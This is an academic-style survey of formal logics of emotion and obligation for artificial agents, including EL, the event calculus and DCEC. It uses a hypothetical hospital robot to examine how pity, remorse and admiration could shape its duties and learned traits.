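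Numerical probabilities seem the obvious way to handle small risks. Gluz and Jaques (2017) developed a logic that includes such probabilities in *A Probabilistic Formalization of the Appraisal for the OCC Event-Based Emotions*. It covers eight emotions about events that affect the agent itself, including joy and fears-confirmed. Each goal has a "desire force", and an event's desirability is that force multiplied by how much the event changes the chance of reaching the goal.

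Their example is a robotic vacuum cleaner called Nicky, which shares a laboratory with a clumsy researcher. Nicky's goal of self-preservation has a force of 100. Being stepped on would reduce its chance of survival from 1 to 0.1, so the undesirability of this event is 100 × 0.9 = 90. When the researcher walks towards it, Nicky estimates a 0.8 likelihood of being stepped on, so the potential for fear is 90 × 0.8 = 72. Subtracting the threshold of 50 gives fear with an intensity of 22, and Nicky sounds an alarm.

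When nobody is approaching, Nicky still gives the event a likelihood of 0.1, but the fear potential is zero. Gluz and Jaques also require the agent to believe that the event will happen next, and belief in their logic requires certainty. Nicky therefore fears only what it is sure is about to happen, even though it separately estimates how likely this is. Without the belief requirement, the fear potential would be 90 × 0.1 = 9, which a more cautious designer could turn into fear by lowering the threshold.

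### Blame without causes

Reproach in EL requires that Ben did something and that the corridor is blocked, but not that he caused the blockage. Adam and colleagues intend the definition only for cases where the agent believes that the result would probably be false without the action, but EL has no formula for that belief.

Without this restriction, the definitions have odd effects. Suppose the ward's ideal is that the corridor is never blocked, and a pipe bursts and floods it, making it impassable, just as Ben whistles. In an ideal world no action is followed by a blocked corridor, so by the robot's standards Ben should not have whistled with that result. The robot did not expect the result either, so it reproaches him for whistling, and because the flood distresses it, it is also angry. By the same reasoning, it reproaches everyone else who did anything at that moment and is ashamed of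 its own last movement.

EL cannot express the missing condition because each of its worlds has only one future. An agent in EL can be unsure which future is real but cannot consider what would have happened if Ben had acted otherwise. Regret depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened. Someone who misses a train regrets leaving late because she thinks she would have caught it if she had left earlier. EL can represent her distress at missing the train but not her regret.

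Adam and colleagues suggest moving to a logic of agency such as STIT, short for "sees to it that", which describes what agents bring about by their choices. One could then say that Ben is to blame for the blockage only if a different choice by him would have left the corridor clear, given what everyone else did. By this test, Ben is to blame if he parks the bed there but not if he whistles. The test fails if two porters each leave a bed in the corridor and either bed alone would have blocked it. Neither porter's choice made a difference, so neither would be to blame. Philosophers and lawyers have the same trouble with duplicate causes, so a robot designer cannot expect to borrow a finished solution.

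### How long an emotion lasts

Done(a, φ) refers only to what an agent has just done, so the robot's reproach towards Ben disappears at the next time step, and so does its anger. Its distress lasts as long as it believes the corridor is blocked. Joy and satisfaction can last forever, which Adam and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

Steunebrink and colleagues separate the triggering of an emotion from the experience of it. An emotion starts with an intensity and a half-life. Its intensity halves after one half-life and, in the version they prefer, falls to zero after two. If the robot's anger starts at 6 at 11:40 with a half-life of 20 minutes, it is 3 at noon and gone by 12:20. Later actions can change the half-life, so if Ben swears at the robot, its anger may last past 12:20.

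As in OCC, an agent does not experience an emotion whose potential is below the threshold. But it can keep experiencing an emotion after the trigger has gone. For example, the robot could still be angry after Ben has moved the bed. An agent need not believe that something has triggered an emotion in it, but a designer can add a rule that the agent always knows which emotions it is experiencing.

The event calculus handles duration differently. It is a first-order logic for describing which events start and end which facts. A fact that can change over time is called a fluent, and it keeps its value until an event changes it. Ben starts the fluent "blocked" when he parks the bed and ends it when he moves the bed. If a designer makes the robot's anger a fluent too, the anger will continue by default, and the designer has to specify what ends it, such as an apology or the end of the shift.

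In *A Discrete Event Calculus Implementation of the OCC Theory of Emotion*, Sarlej and Ryan (2011) used a version of this logic in which time moves in separate steps. To generate stories, they needed to predict how characters would react to events. They tested the system on a selection of Aesop's fables, comparing its output with the emotions that survey respondents expected in the same situations.

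Most of the logics are justified by examples and theorems, so a comparison with people's answers is welcome. It tests several things at once, however. Before a program can appraise a fable, someone has to state what the characters want and which standards they hold, and a good match may owe as much to those choices as to OCC's rules. The survey also shows only what readers expect characters to feel, though for a storyteller that is the right target. (The event calculus is also the basis of DCEC, a logic that adds belief, intention and obligation to it.)

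### Working back from an emotion

A hospital robot often has to reason in the opposite direction, from seeing that Ana is angry to working out why. If it already knows whom she is angry with and about what, it can use EL's definition of anger to infer her beliefs, standards and desires, but usually it knows only that she is upset.

In that case, the robot needs abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The robot knows that the medicine is late and that Ben broke a rule, so it can use the rule for anger to hypothesise that Ana is angry because she has heard about both. Unlike the conclusion of a deduction, this hypothesis may be false even if the robot's premises are all true, since Ana might be angry about something else, such as her lunch.

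This line of work is older than EL. *A Logic for Emotions* (Sanders, 1989) proposed a logic as a basis for reasoning about everyday psychological knowledge. *Learning to Recognize Plans Involving Affect* (O'Rorke, 1989) described AMAL, a program that could explain more than 150 cases, nearly all from a study in which people kept diaries of their emotions. Diary entries are a harder test than fables because nobody wrote them to make a character's feelings clear. However, constructing an explanation for a case does not show that the explanation is true.

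AMAL uses a library of emotion rules and a separate library of general knowledge, which includes rules about which actions people consider blameworthy. If the general library has no rule about blocking a corridor, the program has no basis for linking Ana's anger to what Ben did. EL similarly needs someone to supply the facts about what is ideal.

### From norms to emotions

EL gives norms a definite role. If the ward repeals its rule about corridors, the designer removes one ideal, and the robot's reproach and anger towards Ben both disappear. In FAtiMA, the designer would have to change the appraisal rule as well.

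The other two logics handle standards less fully. The language that Steunebrink and colleagues use has operators for belief, goals, ability, commitment and action, but none for standards. Their definition of gratification counts an action as praiseworthy if it achieves a part of the agent's goal not yet achieved. A robot that stole another patient's medicine to reach Ana on time would count as gratified, because the theft brought it closer to its goal. Gluz and Jaques leave out every emotion that depends on a standard, so Nicky can be afraid of the researcher but cannot reproach her for not looking where she is going.

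EL models how norms affect emotions, but not how emotions affect norms. Adam and colleagues set out to model how mental attitudes lead to emotions and left the reverse for other work. They also assume that ideals never change, which they consider reasonable for short periods. Under this assumption, the robot cannot acquire a duty by making a promise. If delivering Ana's medicine was not ideal before the robot promised to do it, it is not ideal afterwards. The designer would have to write a permanent ideal of the form Idl(promise → deliver), the kind of formula that caused trouble with Chisholm's four sentences.

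A designer can write a norm about an emotion in the same way, for example Idl(pity → help). Even if the robot pities the visitor, it does not follow that helping her is ideal, because the ideal worlds may be ones in which nobody collapses and the robot pities no one. The formula pity → Idl(help) does make helping ideal whenever the robot has pity. But because ideals never change, helping must then have been ideal before the visitor fell, so the robot's pity could at most be a sign of a duty it already had.

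## How could an emotion change what an agent ought to do?

In a logic less strict than EL, where ideals can change, an emotion could affect an agent's obligations in at least five ways. On the ward, it could be:

- A condition of an obligation: O(help | pity). The robot ought to help the visitor if it pities her.
- A weight between conflicting obligations: weight of helping = basic weight + pity. With enough pity, helping the visitor outweighs the promise to Ana.
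- Evidence that someone has broken a norm, or that something matters to someone. If Ana is afraid that her medicine will be late, the robot raises its estimate of how much she needs it by noon.
- A trigger for repair. If the robot has remorse about a broken promise, it makes amends.
- The object of an obligation: O(remorse | broken promise). If the robot breaks its promise, it ought to have remorse.

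The formulas O(help | pity) and O(remorse | broken promise) are made up for the ward robot. Researchers have published versions of the other three roles, mostly to explain what agents do rather than what they ought to do. *Noe* (2021), a paper about norms in simulated societies, lists four links between emotions and norms from earlier work. Agents consider emotions when they reason about norms, keeping or breaking a norm produces emotions, emotions help to enforce norms, and anticipated emotions encourage agents to comply with norms and adopt them as their own. None of these links makes an emotion the reason an obligation exists.

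### Pity as a weight

Suppose the promise to Ana has a weight of 6 and aid to the visitor has a weight of 5. The robot should then deliver the medicine. If pity raises the weight of aid by 2, to 7, the robot should stay. Pity changes what the robot should do only in close cases. If the promise had a weight of 8, the robot should still deliver the medicine.

But it is unclear why pity should add anything. The 5 presumably reflects how bad the collapse is for the visitor, and the robot's pity comes from the same appraisal, so adding 2 for pity counts her suffering twice. The robot also pities only the people it notices, and Ana is two corridors away. If she were lying in view and struggling to breathe, pity might add 2 to the promise as well, and the robot should then deliver, by 8 to 7, even though Ana's need would be the same. If 6 and 5 were the right weights, Ana had the stronger claim,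 and the robot wronged her by staying with someone whose suffering was easier to see.

A designer could make the robot imagine and pity everyone its choice affects. Equal pity on both sides would then cancel out. If the robot pitied Ana more because she needed help more, the basic weight should already have included her greater need.

These numbers may also overstate the conflict. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes giving each norm a satisfaction function, which measures the degree of compliance. Suppose the robot could stay for five minutes until a nurse arrived, and the late delivery would still count as 80% compliance. If the designer multiplied each weight by the degree of compliance, staying would score 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.8 and leaving at once would score 6, so the robot should stay even if it has no pity.

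*Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes* (Taverner, Cordova and colleagues, 2024) proposes a BDI agent that considers emotions when it decides whether to obey a prohibition, such as a speed limit. The agent anticipates its own pride or guilt, and other agents' gratitude or disgust. To anticipate its own emotions about complying, it computes (σ + Δ)², where σ is its current pleasure, from −1 to 1, and Δ is its tendency to have positive emotions. If Δ is 0.2, an agent with a pleasure of 0.4 gets 0.36, but so does a miserable agent with a pleasure of −0.8. It is hard to see why these two should anticipate the same thing. The emotions influence whether an agent obeys the speed limit, but the limit applies to both agents whatever they anticipate.

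Pity could change the obligation itself in a logic that derives obligations from the value of outcomes. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines one kind of obligation this way. An agent ought to bring about whatever is brought about by all the actions that have the highest expected utility given its beliefs. The logic does not represent emotions. A designer could add a robot's pity to the utilities, but would have to explain why the robot's pity for someone in an outcome makes that outcome better.

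### Emotions as evidence

Emotions can more plausibly affect this kind of obligation by changing the robot's beliefs. Suppose helping the visitor is worth 8 if she is seriously ill and 2 if she is only dizzy. At a 50% chance of serious illness, helping has an expected value of 5, less than the delivery's 6. Then the robot sees that the visitor's husband is terrified. He probably knows her medical history, so the robot treats his fear as evidence, as it might a medical chart, and raises its estimate to 80%. Helping is now worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the robot ought to stay.

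A duty of this kind can rest on a mistake. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give the example of an anaesthetist whose patient's chart has the wrong time for his last meal. She kills him by giving an anaesthetic that is deadly after a recent meal, but she is justified in thinking that she ought to give it. They therefore use a separate operator for what an agent objectively ought to do, which does not depend on the agent's beliefs. If the husband panics at every dizzy spell, his fear could mislead the robot in a similar way.

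Emotions can also be evidence of what people care about. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, outline a method for inferring a person's values from her emotions. They base it on OCC and define joy as follows:

joy(a, v) = the agent believes that v is true now and was false before action a, and v is one of the agent's values

An observer who knows that Ana feels joy about v can infer that she values v. Usually, though, the observer sees only the emotion and the action. In Luo and colleagues' example, a robot sees its user become distressed after dropping a cup of coffee. She may care about the cup or about the coffee, so the robot constructs an argument for each. The two arguments attack each other, and the robot accepts neither. Later the user drops an empty cup and is not distressed. This gives the robot an argument that she does not care about the cup, which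 defeats the argument that she does. The argument for the coffee now has no undefeated attacker, so the robot accepts it.

The method treats each observed emotion as concerning only one value, so the robot could not conclude from the first accident that its user cared about both the cup and the coffee. The empty cup might also have survived the fall, in which case her calm would be little evidence of whether she valued it. Luo and colleagues present a short proposal without tests and leave inferring social norms to future work.

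To work out what it owes Ana, the robot needs to know what she values, but it also needs a norm, for example that it should consider a patient's wishes when it plans its route. Another patient might be distressed whenever the robot serves anyone else first, but his distress would not entitle him to be served first.

Ana's anger at Ben is similar evidence that he has broken a norm, since OCC's rule for anger requires her to blame someone. But she may be wrong about what he did, or have standards that the ward does not share. In a program that follows OCC, the robot learns nothing new about Ben from its own reproach, because that reproach comes from its belief that he broke the rule.

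### Remorse as a trigger and as a duty

*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) distinguishes guilt, which moves people to repair what they have done, from shame, which moves them to hide. Remorse in the OCC model includes shame, so a robot with remorse might avoid Ana's room as readily as apologise to her, unless its designer programs it to apologise.

The duty to apologise should depend on the broken promise, not on the remorse: O(apologise | broken promise). The robot then owes Ana an apology even if it has no remorse. Remorse could still make the robot more likely to apologise, or to do so before other tasks.

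The robot might also have a duty to feel remorse. People criticise an apology when they think the person isn't sorry, which suggests that we sometimes expect the feeling as well as the words. Suppose the robot breaks its promise but is in a good mood, which raises its threshold for remorse. It apologises and brings the medicine but feels no remorse. Under O(remorse | broken promise), it has still failed in a duty. But if "ought" implies "can", the robot has this duty only if it can affect its own emotions. If it can't, the duty is better understood as the designer's.

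How a designer writes the duty to feel remorse also matters. In EL, remorse about abandoning the delivery implies that the robot has just abandoned it, and anything implied by something ideal is also ideal. So if a designer writes Idl(remorse), it follows that ideally the robot abandoned the delivery. The conditional form O(remorse | broken promise) avoids this because it compares only worlds in which the robot has broken its promise.

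### Escaping a duty by not feeling

If the robot's only duty to the visitor is O(help | pity), it has no duty to her when it feels no pity. It could therefore avoid the duty by avoiding pity, much as a person might cross the road to avoid seeing a beggar. The robot might learn to take a route around the waiting room, where visitors tend to fall ill, and it would never violate O(help | pity) because it would never feel pity. A hospital could get the same result by buying robots without emotions.

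A designer could close this loophole by adding a duty to have pity: O(pity | collapse). Whether this works depends on how the robot derives one duty from another. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), a paper on writing norms as constraints in a logic program, distinguishes two patterns:

- Factual detachment: p is true, and if p is true then q is obligatory. Therefore q is obligatory.
- Deontic detachment: p is obligatory, and if p is true then q is obligatory. Therefore q is obligatory.

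Suppose a robot ought to pity a visitor who collapses, and ought to help her if it pities her. With factual detachment alone, a robot that feels no pity has no duty to help. With deontic detachment it does, because the duty to help follows from the duty to pity. But then the duty to help depends on the collapse, whether or not the robot feels anything, and the designer could have written O(help | collapse) directly.

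### Whether the emotion is redundant

With O(help | collapse), the robot cannot escape its duty by not feeling pity, but pity no longer seems to affect what the robot ought to do. This is especially clear in EL, where Adam and colleagues define pity in terms of beliefs and a desire, so anyone can rewrite a duty that depends on pity as one that depends on those beliefs and that desire. Few people would make the visitor's claim to the robot's help depend on what the robot desires. Without the desire, the duty depends on what the robot believes about the visitor, which is close to depending on the collapse itself.

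One reply is that a robot cannot check every norm against everything its camera picks up, and that emotion directs its attention to what matters. This applies less to pity, because in OCC the robot must already believe that something bad has happened to the visitor before it can pity her. Pity could keep the robot's attention on her, but something quicker, such as alarm at a sudden fall, would have to draw it there. A program could also direct the robot's attention with a priority score for people who fall and don't get up. Still, the robot needs some way to direct its attention, because if it never notices the visitor, it has no belief about her collapse and so no belief-based duty to help her.

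Another reply is that emotions carry past experience forward. Suppose the robot has met twenty pale, unsteady visitors, six of whom collapsed. If it learned from these cases, it might have some fear for the next such visitor, even though none of its rules mentions paleness. A recorded collapse rate of 30% would contain the same information, but a learned response might also combine signs that nobody thought to record. The response can also mislead the robot. If all twenty visitors had fasted for a blood test, the robot would be too fearful for visitors who had eaten breakfast.

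Adam and colleagues mention findings from neuroscience that people who cannot feel emotions, for example because of brain damage, are unable to make rational decisions. If so, people may need emotions to find out what they ought to do and to do it, though a robot with a different design may not. Both replies support the view that emotion helps an agent notice and perform its duties, but they don't show that the robot owes the visitor more because it pities her.

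### When emotions change standards

The robot reproaches Ben because it accepts the rule about corridors. Its reproach could also affect which rules it accepts. Taverner and colleagues describe something like this in people, though their model leaves it out. People come to adopt norms by repeatedly observing how they and others feel when someone keeps or breaks them.

Such an influence is circular if it is defined without reference to time. Suppose Ben has blocked the corridor. The robot reproaches him if and only if it accepts the rule, and it accepts the rule if and only if it reproaches him. The robot could do both or neither, and the two conditions don't determine which.

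Time-stamps solve this problem. The robot's standards at 11:40 determine its reproach at 11:40, and that reproach can change its standards only from 11:41. Given the standards it starts with, the robot can work out each later step. The logic in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), which uses admiration in learning from others, has a suitable notation in which each emotion is a fluent that records the agents involved, the event, and its time.

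Even with time-stamps, the standards can drift. Suppose the rule about corridors has a weight of 4, and each violation produces reproach as strong as the rule's current weight, which then rises by a tenth of that strength. After one violation the weight is 4.4, and after five it is about 6.4. The rule now outweighs the promise to Ana, which has a weight of 6, although blocked corridors do no more harm than before. With a different formula, repeated violations could instead weaken the robot's response until it ignored the rule.

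To prevent this, a designer can protect some core duties from the robot's emotions, such as the duty not to harm patients, and let the weights of minor rules vary within limits. EL is the strictest case because it fixes every ideal. Fixed duties also remove the circularity, because the robot's emotions then depend on standards that they cannot change. However, the robot cannot correct a core duty that its designers got wrong, no matter how much distress that duty causes on the ward.

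### Duties that arise from violations

The robot's duty to apologise is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which means it applies only because the robot has failed in another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that such obligations come up in discussions of guilt, blame, punishment and reparation. Standard deontic logic handles them poorly, as Chisholm's story of Jones and his neighbours showed.

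Furbach and Schon used an automated theorem prover to find the same kind of contradiction in four statements about theft: a person ought not to steal, he steals, if he steals he ought to be punished, and if he does not steal he ought not to be punished. Many legal codes have rules like these and would count as contradictory as soon as somebody committed a theft.

Giving up the principle that duties never conflict would leave a further problem. Let k be "the robot delivers by noon" and a be "the robot apologises for being late". The robot is late, so given O(k) and ¬k → O(a), both O(k) and O(a) hold. The usual rules combine these into O(k ∧ a), which means that the robot ought to deliver on time and apologise for being late. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. Nobody giving the robot its rules would have meant this, although it is not a contradiction, since a robot could deliver on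 time and apologise by mistake.

Another solution uses different operators for ideal and actual obligations. Ideally, the robot ought to deliver on time and not apologise, but given that it will be late, it actually ought to apologise. The philosophers José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a version in which an agent's actual obligations depend partly on what it has decided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. For example, suppose the robot decides at 11:15 to be late, although it still has time to change its mind. If only actual obligations guided it, it would prepare its apology when it should be hurrying to Ana.

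Adding times to the obligations handles this case better. At 11:00 the robot can still deliver by noon, so it ought to do that and ought not to apologise at 12:30. At noon the delivery is late and the robot can no longer change this, so from then on it ought to apologise at 12:30. The two duties about the apology do not conflict because they hold at different times.

Adding times to obligations does not help when a violation and the duty it creates hold at the same moment. In an example from the computer scientists Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, a cottage has three rules: there ought to be no dog, there ought to be no warning sign if there is no dog, and there ought to be a sign if there is a dog. The rules seem sensible, but when there is a dog, many logics with times derive that there both ought and ought not to be a sign now.

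Remorse about a continuing wrong has the same structure. Suppose the robot is ignoring Ana's calls for help. It ought not to be ignoring her, and if it were not ignoring her, it ought to have no remorse about ignoring her. Since it is ignoring her, it ought to have remorse now. Starting the duty to have remorse one step later would not remove the conflict, because the robot would still be ignoring Ana at that step. A designer could instead keep the duty in its conditional form, O(remorse | ignoring Ana), and never derive the plain duty O(remorse). This avoids the contradiction, but the robot would then need another rule for when to act on a conditional duty.

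## How was admiration added to a logic of belief and obligation?

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) adds belief, intention and obligation to the event calculus and includes a rule for when to act on a conditional duty. A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute has used it to automate several ethical principles. In May 2018, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* added a few OCC emotions to DCEC so that a machine could pick out good people by admiring them and then learn their habits. In December 2018, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh revised the method in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* and ran part of it on a computer.

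### From obligation to intention

Operators in DCEC name an agent and a time. For the ward robot at time t, the three that matter most are:

- B(robot, t, φ): the robot believes φ.
- I(robot, t, φ): the robot intends φ.
- O(robot, t, φ, χ): if φ holds, the robot ought to see that χ happens.

K (knowledge) and P (perception) work like B. O is a conditional obligation with an agent and a time added, and it becomes a prohibition when χ is the statement that an action does not happen. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), this form of O blocks the standard contradictions that arise for an unconditional "ought".

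Suppose a visitor has collapsed. The rule for acting on a duty has three premises:

1. B(robot, t, collapse)
2. B(robot, t, O(robot, t, collapse, help))
3. O(robot, t, collapse, help)

It follows that K(robot, t, I(robot, t, help)), so the robot intends to help and knows that it does. The first premise requires only a belief, so the robot would still intend to help if the visitor had knelt to look for an earring and it mistook this for a collapse. The third premise requires the duty to be real, so a robot that wrongly believed it ought to search visitors' bags would not form the intention to do so by this rule. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, use a simpler rule without the third premise. The two beliefs are then enough to give the agent a goal, so the robot would adopt searching bags as a goal.

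Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied the three-premise rule to a case in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. The agent knows its situation and believes, correctly, that it ought to save both. The rule then yields an intention that neither person die. The researchers wrote this duty in by hand, as experimenters do when they tell participants to save the people on the track, but they would have preferred the agent to derive it from more basic premises.

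The rule does not resolve conflicts between duties. If the ward robot believes that it made a promise to Ana and that a visitor has collapsed, and both duties are real, it intends both to deliver on time and to stay. A companion rule states that an agent later perceives whatever it intended, because the model leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. So the robot would perceive itself doing both, which is impossible. A designer could avoid this by writing the exception into the condition, so that the robot ought to deliver if it has promised and nobody has collapsed.

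### Proofs instead of possible worlds

The modal operators in DCEC, such as B and O, get their meaning from the rules for using them in proofs. Unlike EL, DCEC does not use possible worlds.

This makes DCEC easy to extend, since a researcher can add an operator by writing rules for it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added one for an effect that serves as a means to another effect. They needed it for the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful actions if the good sufficiently outweighs the harm and the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means. People can also check the proofs to see why a machine acted as it did. But logics with possible worlds can have proofs too, so this advantage is no reason to give up possible worlds.

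Beliefs need special rules in either kind of logic. Suppose the robot believes that the person who left the bed broke a rule, but does not know that this person was Ben. Ordinary first-order logic allows "the person who left the bed" to be replaced with "Ben", since they are the same person. The robot would then believe that Ben broke the rule, and could reproach him without having learned that he was there.

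The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by replacing each statement about belief or obligation with a single opaque symbol. It then runs an ordinary first-order prover, which cannot substitute anything inside the symbol. If that fails, ShadowProver applies the rules for belief and obligation to the original statements and tries again.

DCEC's agents still reason unrealistically. They believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The 2018 papers describe this as a better model of organisations and strategic actors than of ordinary people. The agents also keep their beliefs forever. If the robot believes that the visitor collapsed at 11:50 and later believes that she did not, it holds both beliefs. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it would then believe everything. A working robot would need a way to withdraw a belief, and the published rules do not include one.

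The group also wanted to express general statements about objects, such as "whenever the robot talks with anyone". They considered the logic of Adam and colleagues comprehensive but not expressive enough for this, because it is propositional.

### Emotions as fluents

Each emotion in this version of DCEC is a fluent. Whether it holds depends mainly on two utility functions from the May paper:

- ν(a, f, t) is how good fluent f is for agent a at time t.
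- μ(f, t) is how good f is for everyone, which is the sum of ν over all agents.

The total utility of an event is the utility of the fluents it started minus the utility of the fluents it ended, summed over each time step after the event up to a horizon H.

Suppose Ben moves his bed and the horizon is five steps away. This event ends the fluent "blocked", which is worth −2 to Ana at each step, so the event is worth 5 × 2 = 10 to her. It also starts a backache worth −1 to Ben at each step, or −5 in total. The event's utility summed over everyone is 10 − 5 = 5.

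The choice of horizon can change the sign of the result. Suppose an operation ends a pain worth −1 a day but causes soreness worth −3 a day for two days. The operation's total is 2 − 6 = −4 over two days and 10 − 6 = 4 over ten.

An agent a has joy about an event at time t′ if:

- Θ(a, t′) holds, where Θ is a condition that decides whether the agent reacts at all;
- a believes that the event's total utility for a is positive; and
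- a believes that the event starts nothing bad for a.

The last condition rules out most ordinary joys. If Ana's medicine is worth 10 to her but leaves a bitter taste worth −1, she feels no joy about getting it. She feels no distress either, because distress requires a negative total and no good effects. In both OCC and EL, she could be pleased about the medicine and displeased about the taste.

The condition Θ is meant to capture the OCC idea that an agent is pleased or displeased. If Θ always holds, the agent reacts readily to events, and if it never holds, the agent has no emotions. Neither paper specifies when Θ holds between these extremes. It could depend on mood, much as OCC's thresholds do, but someone would still have to define how.

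Even with such a rule, Θ would be too coarse because it specifies an agent and a time but no event. At any moment, the robot would react either to every event that meets the other conditions or to none, so it could not admire a nurse while remaining unmoved by a minor piece of good news.

Θ also does not distinguish pleased from displeased. The May paper lists pity and gloating among the emotions it might cover but gives no formulas for them. Since they differ only in whether the agent is displeased or pleased, formulas that used Θ for both would be identical, and a robot that pitied the visitor would also be gloating over her. Separate conditions for "pleased" and "displeased" would fix this, provided they also named the event.

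### Whom the robot admires

In the May paper, agent a admires agent b's action if Θ holds and a believes that:

- a and b are different agents;
- the action's total utility for everyone is positive; and
- the action starts nothing bad overall.

The December definition drops the last condition. It also requires *a* to believe that the action has already happened, which the May formula did not require. The table applies both definitions to four invented cases, assuming that Θ holds.

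| Action | Total utility | May 2018 | December 2018 | OCC theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon's operation brings a benefit of 10 and pain of 1 | 9 | Not admired | Admired | Admired, if the observer's standards favour it |
| A porter enters a burning room to save a patient, fails, and hurts his hand | −2 | Not admired | Not admired | Admired, if the observer values courage |
| A nurse steals a drug, which helps her patient by 10 and leaves another patient worse off by 4 | 6 | Not admired | Admired | Not admired, if the observer condemns theft |
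| Ben kicks his bed in a temper and happens to clear the corridor | 10 | Admired | Admired | Not admired, if the observer sees only bad temper |

The surgeon fails the May test because even a small bad effect blocks admiration. This is too strict, since many admirable actions have some bad effect on someone. The result also depends on how the designer describes the effects. If the operation is described as ending the patient's comfort, worth 1, instead of starting a pain worth −1, the total is still 9, but the operation now starts nothing bad, so the robot admires the surgeon. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoided this problem in their earlier work on double effect, where an agent must intend neither to start something bad nor to end something good.

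The December definition handles the surgeon's case better but wrongly counts the thief as admirable. Neither version counts the porter as admirable, because both base admiration on an action's results. In OCC, admiration depends on the observer's standards, which a brave attempt can meet even if it fails.

DCEC has most of what a better definition would need. The definition could require the observer to believe that the action was not forbidden and that the person intended a good effect and no bad one. The porter and the surgeon would meet it. The nurse would not if theft is forbidden, and Ben would not because he did not mean to clear the corridor. However, the observer would also admire every porter who wheels a bed to the right ward. Preventing that would require something like OCC's expectation deviation, which would limit admiration to people who do more than their role requires.

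### Learning from exemplars

The learning method is based on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's exemplarist virtue theory. People can use the word "water" correctly without knowing what water is made of, because they can point to some water and mean anything of the same kind. Zagzebski thinks moral terms work similarly. People point to someone they admire, an exemplar, and study her to find out what makes her good. They may later change their minds about her.

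Govindarajulu and colleagues suggest that a robot with stable traits might be easier for people to understand and predict. They do not claim that machines should follow virtue ethics rather than other moral theories.

On the ward, the December procedure would go as follows:

1. The robot admires a nurse at least n times, which makes her an exemplar for it.
2. It watches what she does. When Maria collapses, the nurse stops to help, and she does the same when John collapses.
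3. It generalises over these situations by replacing the parts that differ with a variable. "Maria has collapsed" and "John has collapsed" become "x has collapsed".
4. It adopts the resulting trait, which pairs a situation with an action. From then on, whenever anyone collapses, it stops to help.

Step 3 uses anti-unification, which finds the pattern that several expressions share. Researchers have used it to learn programs from a few examples. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose generalisation because people can learn a virtue from one or a few cases, or from being told, whereas many statistical methods need a large number of examples.

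Several details of the procedure could lead the robot to learn the wrong thing. The formula for an exemplar counts the time steps at which the robot has admiration, not the number of good actions. If the threshold n is 3 and admiration for a single action lasts three time steps, that action is enough to make someone an exemplar.

The December definition also sets a loose standard for having a trait. It requires only that an exemplar perform the action in at least m situations, while the May paper requires her to perform it in a large fraction of the relevant situations. If m is 3, a nurse who tells the truth to a hundred patients and lies to three others has both honesty and lying as traits. Both can generalise to "talking with a patient", and the robot would adopt them both.

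The robot also copies traits unrelated to why it admired the exemplar. If a nurse saves lives but habitually leaves trolleys in the corridor, the robot learns to leave them there too. Zagzebski's idea of studying an exemplar allows the learner to separate the exemplar's virtues from bad habits, but the formal rule for adopting traits does not include this step.

Govindarajulu and colleagues also define virtue in general. An agent is virtuous if at least n agents regard it as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents share. The published formula for a virtue omits the requirement that these agents be virtuous, so a habit of interrupting people would count as a virtue if enough agents had it. Even with that requirement restored, the definition depends on how good the admirers' judgement is.

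That judgement comes from the utility function, which the designer must supply or the robot must acquire in some other way. In Zagzebski's theory, admiration helps people find out what is good, but in the formal version the robot needs a standard for good results before it can admire anyone. A programmer could therefore delete admiration, losing only Θ, and have the robot look directly for people whose actions have had good results at least n times. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the utility functions is an open question.

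### The honest seller

Govindarajulu and colleagues extended ShadowProver with the new definitions and ran it on a small example. In the example, a seller has two items, one new and one old, and describes both accurately when asked. A second agent watches and has beliefs about what the seller is thinking.

From this, the second agent learns a trait that one can write as:

⟨it believes that x is true and that saying x has positive total utility, say x⟩

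When someone then asks about a new item, the second agent describes it accurately. The prover took 3.6 seconds to produce the answer.

The example shows that the prover can infer a general trait from observed behaviour and then derive a new action from that trait. It does not test admiration, because the researchers gave the prover the fact that the second agent regards the seller as an exemplar, rather than having it derive this from the agent's admiration.

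The trait it learned is also weaker than ordinary honesty. Suppose an item is old, and saying so would save the buyer 20 euros and cost the seller 20. If utility is measured in euros, the total is zero, so the trait does not require the agent to mention the item's age. The May paper included a similar example, worked by hand, with broken and unbroken items, and its trait had no such exception. But that trait depended on the item's actual condition, and an agent can act only on what it believes the condition to be.

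### Admiration and obligation

The obligation operator O does not appear in the definitions of admiration, exemplars or learned traits. If the robot admires the nurse and copies her, it acquires a habit of helping people who collapse, but no new duty to help them. Its duty to deliver Ana's medicine stays the same. Of the five roles an emotion could play in relation to obligations, admiration comes closest to evidence, because the robot uses it as a sign that someone may be worth copying.

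A learned trait can still conflict with an obligation. Suppose the ward forbids the robot to tell patients their test results, but the robot has learned from the nurse to answer patients' questions truthfully. When Ana asks for her results, the rule for obligations gives the robot an intention not to tell her, while the learned trait makes it tell her. The papers do not provide a rule for deciding between them.

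A designer could turn learned traits into duties by adding a rule that if the robot has learned to do α in situation σ, then O(robot, t, σ, α). Admiration would then affect the robot's obligations, but the robot would also have a duty to leave trolleys in the corridor if its exemplar did. It would be safer to let the robot act on a learned trait only when no prohibition applies.

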